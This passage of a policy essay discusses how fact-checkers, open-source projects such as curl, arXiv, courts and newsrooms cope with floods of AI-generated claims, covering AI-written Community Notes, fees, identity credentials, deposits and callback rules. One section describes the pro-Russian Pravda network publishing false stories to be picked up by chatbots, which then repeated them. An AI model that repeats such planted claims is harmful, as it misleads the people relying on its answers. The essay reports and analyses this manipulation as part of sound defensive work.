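More ratings would not settle every dispute. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no public note on 93.1% of the false midterm election claims it identified on X. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged. Officials and the Associated Press disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems proposed notes to correct them, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear.

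### New events and shared mistakes

An AI system can't find evidence that nobody has published. If a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, someone who knows what happened has to explain it, and on election day that person is busy running the election. Even when officials do respond, DiResta's bot often can't read the answer, because many government sites and social platforms block automated visitors. It then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat the information elsewhere.

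AI notes also depend on the work of news agencies and fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's system cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and the R Street Institute found that AI writers often cited Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP's fact-checkers. If platforms cut funding for fact-checkers because AI notes look like a substitute, the AI will have fewer checks to cite.

Another problem is that similar AI systems can miss the same errors. If two independent checkers each miss 5% of errors, both will miss only 0.25%, but if they use the same model and read the same pages, both could miss nearly 5%. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all public Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and DiResta later reported that X ran the six dominant AI writers. Miller and colleagues' system uses versions of Grok both to write notes and to decide which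 to reject, so its second check is not fully independent. Human raters offer some protection, but a confident note with links to its sources may persuade them even when it is wrong.

### The Pravda network

Propagandists can exploit AI checkers by publishing false stories for them to find. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and other propaganda outlets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, cites counts of over 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 articles a day. Researchers think the sites are aimed mainly at AI systems, because few people read them. TildeOpen's developers removed the sites from the model's training data.

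In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, often citing the network's articles. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot who Russian media said had been killed in Ukraine. Several chatbots presented the death as fact.

NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was promoting, so that share is not the error rate for ordinary questions. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product to counter such claims. Later in 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a small independent test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% cited websites linked to the Kremlin, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.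 The researchers found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. They thought chatbots cited its sites mainly because reputable outlets had published little on the subject.

Sadeghi agrees that the problem is worst in these "data voids". Nearly all the chatbots NewsGuard tested gave accurate answers about the Russian massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered extensively. They did worse on obscure stories and in languages with fewer reliable sources.

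This makes the Pravda network a minor problem for most users, but a more serious one for fact-checkers, because every new claim is obscure at first. An agent that searches for a rumour ten minutes after it appears may find only pages planted by the people who started it. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, warn that coordinated AI agents could fill such information gaps quickly.

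Blocking known sites helps only partly. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sites. A fact-checking system could search only approved sources, as the Japanese benchmark requires, but it would then miss a local witness or a small newspaper that had the story first.

### AI summaries for analysts and executives

An AI summary saves reading time but has to be checked. Suppose an analyst has 60 reports that take five minutes each to read, or five hours in all. An AI condenses them into a page with 20 claims, which takes five minutes to read. If the analyst then traces every claim to its source, at five minutes per claim, the summary still saves over three hours. Without those checks it saves nearly five hours, but if each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the page has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

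A summary can also hide the signs that readers use to judge sources. If one planted story appears on 50 websites, the summary may describe it as widely reported, and the reader won't see that the articles share an origin. Krohley wants the US military to use its own AI agents to filter out synthetic material, but warns that without independent reports from people on the ground, commanders will be unable to vet their systems' output.

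People seldom check the sources of an AI summary when they search the web. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summaries on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They may not have believed the summaries, and many of their questions were probably trivial. A Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 office workers found that people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its work, but this result relies on self-reports. Neither study shows how a trained analyst would treat a summary before an important decision.

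Rickli and Knappe recommend that organisations adopt procedures for verifying information before it influences decisions. Staff can limit these checks to the claims a decision depends on. If a decision to close a factory depends on three of the 20 claims, someone can trace those three in 15 minutes. Rickli and Knappe also suggest in-house models trained on verified data, but such a model would have no information about a rumour that started that morning unless it searched a web flooded with AI-generated content.

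### Which checking costs fall with AI prices

| Part of the work | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|
| Matching claims, translating, reading sources and drafting | Cost falls with AI prices |
| Web searches, paid databases and satellite pictures | Little direct effect, because other companies set the prices |
| Waiting for a witness or official | None |
| Reviewing a verdict or rating a note | None, unless people review less carefully |

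Cheaper AI could make checking more expensive relative to writing, even when checks are fully automated. In *VEX-Bench*, each check cost 17.86 cents, of which 11.46 cents went to web searches. If AI prices fell 13-fold and search prices stayed the same, a check would cost about 12 cents, a third less than before. But an article would cost only a tenth of a cent, so a check would cost over 100 times as much as an article, up from 12 times. Cheaper searches, or a store of evidence that many checkers could share, would lower this ratio.

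If a human checker costs $200 a day, a 15-minute review costs $6.25, compared with about 18 cents for the agent's work. The total is a small fraction of the $200 for a full day's check, but making the AI free would reduce it by less than 3%.

A desk could save more by shortening each review. At five minutes each, the single checker who used to manage 20 claims a day could review 96. The desk would then cover nearly half of the 200 claims in the earlier example, instead of a tenth. But at a cent per fake, an attacker could cut that share back to a tenth by spending another $7.60 a day, unless software recognised the new fakes as copies.

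## Fees, limits and identity checks on who may submit

An institution that can't check claims fast enough can try to receive fewer of them. Fees, quotas and identity checks lower the arrival rate λ by adding friction, which is any requirement of time, money, effort or identification that limits how much a sender can submit.

### Rate limits, allowlists and postage

Network engineers have long used rate limits and allowlists to restrict requests to servers. A rate limit caps how many requests a server accepts from one address in a given time, and an allowlist admits only addresses the operator already trusts. If a server accepts ten requests a minute from each address, a botnet of 10,000 machines can still send 100,000 a minute. An allowlist would stop the botnet but also block every legitimate user whose address isn't on it.

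In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to discourage bulk email without identifying senders. Before sending an email, a computer would have to solve a puzzle whose answer took some time to find but almost none to check. Each solution would work for only one message and recipient. At ten seconds per puzzle, someone who sent ten emails a day would hardly notice, but a million emails would occupy one computer for nearly four months.

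A fee of one cent per message would come to ten cents for ten messages and $10,000 for a million, which would make most spam unprofitable. In 2008, Californian researchers measured a spam campaign for an online pharmacy in which about 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700. A one-cent fee would have added $3.5 million to the cost of sending those emails.

*Flooded Zones Part 2* concludes that Dwork and Naor's idea of making senders solve computational puzzles failed to curb bulk email. Most mail programs would have had to require the puzzles, and spammers could have used hijacked computers to solve them. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in 2004 that puzzles hard enough to deter spammers would also hold up many legitimate senders.

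A fee per message deters a sender only if it exceeds the average gain from a message. Spam earns a tiny fraction of a cent per email, so a one-cent fee would make it unprofitable. But a trader who could make $50,000 if people believed a false story about a company would still profit after paying $10,000 to send it a million times.

A flood can also be profitable even if nobody accepts any of the fake claims. Suppose someone would gain $100,000 if the desk described earlier missed a true report, and could cause that by submitting 190 fakes. The desk would have to charge more than $526 per claim to make the flood unprofitable, and a witness with a genuine video would have to pay the same fee.

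A related principle is to make the sender do more work than the recipient. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) describes how the designers of LOCKSS, a system for preserving digital documents, tried to make a computer requesting a service always do more work than the one supplying it. Institutions that accept written submissions used to get some of this protection automatically.

### Writing as a hidden filter

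Narayanan argues that organisations relied on the effort of writing to limit what they received, and that AI has removed that effort. Suppose a job is worth $2,000 more to an applicant than the alternative, and the application takes an hour that the applicant values at $25. Someone with a 10% chance of getting the job expects to gain $200 and applies, while someone with a 1% chance expects to gain only $20 and doesn't.

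A cybersecurity company in Narayanan's collection of examples cut the time to write a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. The same 20-fold reduction would lower the cost of the job application from $25 to $1.25, and both people would apply.

A $25 fee would deter applicants who are unlikely to succeed, as the effort of writing an application once did, but it would be harder on poor people than on rich ones. The writing requirement wasn't fair either, because an application that takes one person an hour takes much longer for someone working in a second language. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments often make procedures difficult on purpose to ration demand. Some people who now use AI to get through those procedures probably had a good case all along.

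Readers can sometimes restore some of the screening that AI-generated submissions weaken. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. AI improved the essays, but applicants who used it were admitted less often than otherwise similar applicants who didn't. In an experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI-written essays, and they gave lower ratings to those they suspected. Marking down suspected essays also penalises applicants wrongly suspected of using AI, and essays written by newer models may be harder to recognise.

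### What happened when curl stopped paying for bug reports

Curl is free software that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its developers have tried several ways to make submitting reports harder and have published some of the results. From 2019 the project offered a "bug bounty", a cash reward for reporting a security flaw, and it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The average reward was about $1,150, so even a 1% chance of one was worth far more than the few cents it cost to generate a report.

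In 2025, reports to curl's bug bounty program more than doubled, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5%. Many described functions that did not exist or crashes that had never happened. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, first tried milder measures. According to LWN, a news site about free software, a form asking people submitting reports whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but not enough.

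The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* and related posts that it didn't charge for reports instead because international payments and refunds would have created more work, and a fee would have kept out some people who had found real flaws.

| Period | Rewards | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
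| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fell substantially | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The fall in February suggests that ending the rewards helped, but the project had also moved to a different reporting site, which may have discouraged people from submitting. It returned to the original site in March, still without rewards, and received more reports than ever. Rewards alone can't explain the earlier flood, because similar projects that also paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, had no meaningful increase over the same year.

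The reports improved because AI tools improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes most of the new reports as very high quality, although almost all involved AI. When asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Better reports created more work. The figures imply that the team was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as in 2025, but also nearly 80% more reports that didn't describe one, though many of those described ordinary bugs worth fixing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) says each report takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. It also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software, that reviewing the findings from a $315 AI scan of one large program would cost $128,000.

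In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He argued that the project can't ignore accurate reports merely because AI helped to find them. For a spell that month, the project received about ten new reports a day, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). It also began limiting each contributor to two open "pull requests", or proposed changes to the code, whether or not they used AI.

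Some of the AI-generated reports curl received came from a free Anthropic scanning service that the project had chosen to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities from the service. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last report was completely wrong, since its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

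Some people who sent security reports to curl wanted money or credit, and others were trying to make widely used software safer. None of them seems to have set out to overwhelm the project. Making reporting harder or more expensive would discourage many of them, but criminals with the same AI tools could still find the flaws that went unreported.

### Limits on scientific papers

ArXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has tightened its submission rules. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review. In January 2026 a university email address stopped being enough to qualify a new author, and most new authors now need an established author to vouch for them.

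In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers containing clear proof that the authors hadn't checked AI output, such as invented references. The announcement, quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1*, sets a one-year ban for the authors. After that, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first.

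Though it places no burden on other authors, the ban catches only careless ones. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's co-founder, says that moderators often can't recognise AI slop even by skimming the full text. Requiring peer review first also moves the screening to journals and conferences, which have their own backlogs. No published figures seem to show how any of these rules changed the number or quality of arXiv submissions.

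Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared. A study by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, also described in *Flooded Zones Part 1*, attributes the rise mainly to AI, because papers with little or no AI text declined while all other categories grew. Papers with heavier AI use tended to be harder to read. The evidence from other journals is less clear. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of editors associated AI with more submissions but found no common cause or effect on quality.

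Reviewers use AI too. The detection company Pangram judged that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference. Using AI may help reviewers keep up, but an author who receives such a review can't be sure that anyone read the paper.

Some organisations have tried to restrict only the people who submit the most. The US National Institutes of Health limited researchers to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced a $100 fee per paper for 2026 but waived it when none of the authors had submitted another paper. Most people could still submit without paying, while a group sending 50 papers would owe $5,000.

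New rules can also hurt applicants who have already made plans. Munger's *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* criticises the European Research Council for retroactively changing its main grant scheme, and argues that institutions should use AI as an excuse to fix procedures that were already failing.

*Flow-by-Flow* predicts that limits on the number of submissions will also lead AI users to make each one longer and more complicated. If a cap halves the number of papers but each takes two and a half times as long to review, total review work rises by a quarter. Submissions should grow in length and complexity fastest where preparing them consists of writing, as with patent or legal documents, and more slowly where applicants must run clinical trials or do fieldwork.

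Government services face the same choice. For *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other reputable sources linked to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues think fees, limits and extra capacity could stop most floods. Fees and other barriers work fastest, but often make public services less accessible.

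### One account for each person

A limit of two submissions per account does little if a sender can open a thousand accounts. Platforms have tried to prevent this by verifying accounts, but what they check varies widely. One of the accounts that spread the fake Pentagon picture in 2023 had a paid badge, which showed only that someone had bought a subscription.

"Proof of personhood" aims to show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who they are. In one design, a trusted issuer checks someone's identity once and gives them a digital credential. When the person joins a website, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential and creates a code that is the same each time for that website but different for every other. The website can detect a second account because the code repeats, but two websites can't track someone by comparing codes.

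With such credentials, a desk could limit each person to three claims a day. An attacker would then need 64 people's credentials to send 190 fakes in a day. If people rented theirs out for $10 a day, the flood would cost $640 instead of $1.90. That would stop a prankster, but probably not a government. A credential also doesn't show whether a claim is true or whether the sender used AI to write it.

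The issuer needs a way to recognise people who have already registered. It can use official documents, but the World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have none. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead, but people can't replace an iris after a leak as they could a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data in Spain.

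South Korea tried a cruder approach from 2007, requiring people to verify their identities before commenting on large websites. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it restricted anonymous speech without clearly reducing illegal posts. The rule had also made commenting difficult for foreigners without a Korean registration number.

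Private credentials avoid some of these problems, but a whistleblower may not trust a promise of anonymity. *Flooded Zones Part 2* objects that measures against fake people also make participation somewhat harder for real ones, and expects platforms to resist anything that discourages users. A newsroom or agency that uses credentials could keep a smaller channel for people without them. Attackers would use that channel too, but the main one would be protected.

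### Honest outsiders and refundable deposits

Fees and other hurdles tend to deter honest outsiders first. A lobbying firm can pay a fee and fill in forms every week, while someone with one important thing to report may give up at the first obstacle. Outsiders may also rely most on AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that about 14% of recent complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers, excluding those on standard forms, show signs of AI drafting. First-time filers submitted a disproportionate share of these complaints. Courts dismissed them more often than others, so AI seems to have helped people file but not win. A blanket ban on AI drafting would still exclude some newcomers with a good case.

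A refundable deposit is meant to charge only people who waste the recipient's time. British parliamentary candidates, for instance, pay £500 and get it back if they win more than 5% of the vote. Suppose a desk asks for $20 with each claim and returns it if the claim proves genuine or an honest mistake. If the desk wrongly keeps 5% of honest senders' deposits, honest senders lose an average of $1 per claim, while a sender whose fakes are caught 95% of the time loses an average of $19 per fake.

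A refundable deposit works only if the desk can check the claims. If 200 claims arrived with a $20 deposit each, 190 of them were fake, and the desk had time to check 20 at random, it would check about 19 fakes and one genuine claim. If it refunded the deposits on unchecked claims, the attacker would lose only about $380. If it kept them, about nine of the ten honest senders would lose their money because the desk had run out of time. Refunding is fairer, though the attacker would still have to tie up $3,800 while the claims were pending.

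Even a refundable $20 deposit excludes people who have no bank card or are in a country under sanctions. The desk could waive the deposit for a person's first claim, but it would then need proof of personhood to stop attackers from repeatedly posing as newcomers. Alternatively, a known organisation could vouch for a newcomer and risk its own deposit, though this favours people who already have connections.

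### Deciding before the checks are finished

Some claims will still arrive faster than anyone can check them, and a few will be urgent. An institution can prepare by agreeing on whom to hear first, how to confirm an urgent request, when to act on incomplete evidence and when to pause.

#### Reserved channels

A newsroom could give an emergency service or election office its own telephone line and set aside staff time to answer it. EU law already requires online platforms to give priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers". Reserving staff time slows service for everyone else. Suppose four of the 16 claims that reach the desk each day come from known sources, and the desk, which can check 20 claims a day, reserves enough time to check six a day from those sources. The simple queue formula then gives both groups an average wait of half a day for an answer, compared with a quarter of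 a day if they shared the time. But if strangers then sent 200 fakes, known sources would still get an answer in half a day on average.

The desk can reduce the delay by letting strangers use any reserved time that known sources don't need. It also has to allow for a known source being wrong or hacked. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the Dow Jones index briefly fell by more than 140 points. If staff check messages from known sources less carefully, an attacker may try to steal one account instead of sending thousands of fakes.

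#### Calling back

Someone who receives an urgent request can call the supposed sender on a number already on file, not one given in the message. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A separate call to one of the real colleagues would probably have exposed the fraud.

A ten-minute call does little harm when the request is for a payment, but the delay could kill people when the message is an evacuation order. A missile from North Korea could reach Hawaii in about 20 minutes, so a warning delayed by half an hour of unanswered calls would be useless. The procedure therefore needs a second person to call and a plan for when neither answers. Otherwise an attacker could block a genuine order by keeping two telephones busy.

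#### Thresholds for action

Officials can decide in advance how likely a danger must be before they act. Suppose evacuating a building costs $10,000 and failing to evacuate it in a real emergency costs $1 million. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 1%. If one in 50 similar threats is genuine, the chance is 2%, so officials should evacuate.

Now suppose an attacker sends 200 more threats that look the same. The chance that any one of them is genuine falls to one in 250, so under the rule the manager ignores them all. The attacker has suppressed the response to a real threat for about $2, without making anyone believe a fake. A better threshold would depend on evidence that is hard to forge, such as a smoke alarm or a call from someone known to be in the building. But waiting for that evidence would be disastrous if the threat were real and the first sign were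 an explosion.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, and to keep reports of high-severity and critical flaws private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says that staff could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below the high-severity line. Public reporting doesn't reduce the total work per report, and it gives criminals slightly longer to exploit a published flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts that added risk only for flaws that are "not terrible".

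#### Short delays

A short pause is most useful before an irreversible decision. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This can protect a customer's life savings, but delaying a legitimate payment could make a house purchase fall through.

Suppose a video appears to show a chemical leak at a factory, and the manager thinks there is a 30% chance it is fake. An inspection would take two hours. An unnecessary shutdown would cost $1 million, so waiting for the inspection saves $300,000 on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if two more hours of a real leak would cost less than about $430,000. If the leak could kill someone, the manager should shut the factory before inspecting it.

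An attacker may want the delay itself, as the Allied deception planners did before the Normandy landings. If each new rumour restarted the two-hour wait, a fake every hour could keep the manager from ever deciding. The pause therefore needs a fixed end, and the manager should decide beforehand what to do if the inspection isn't finished by then.
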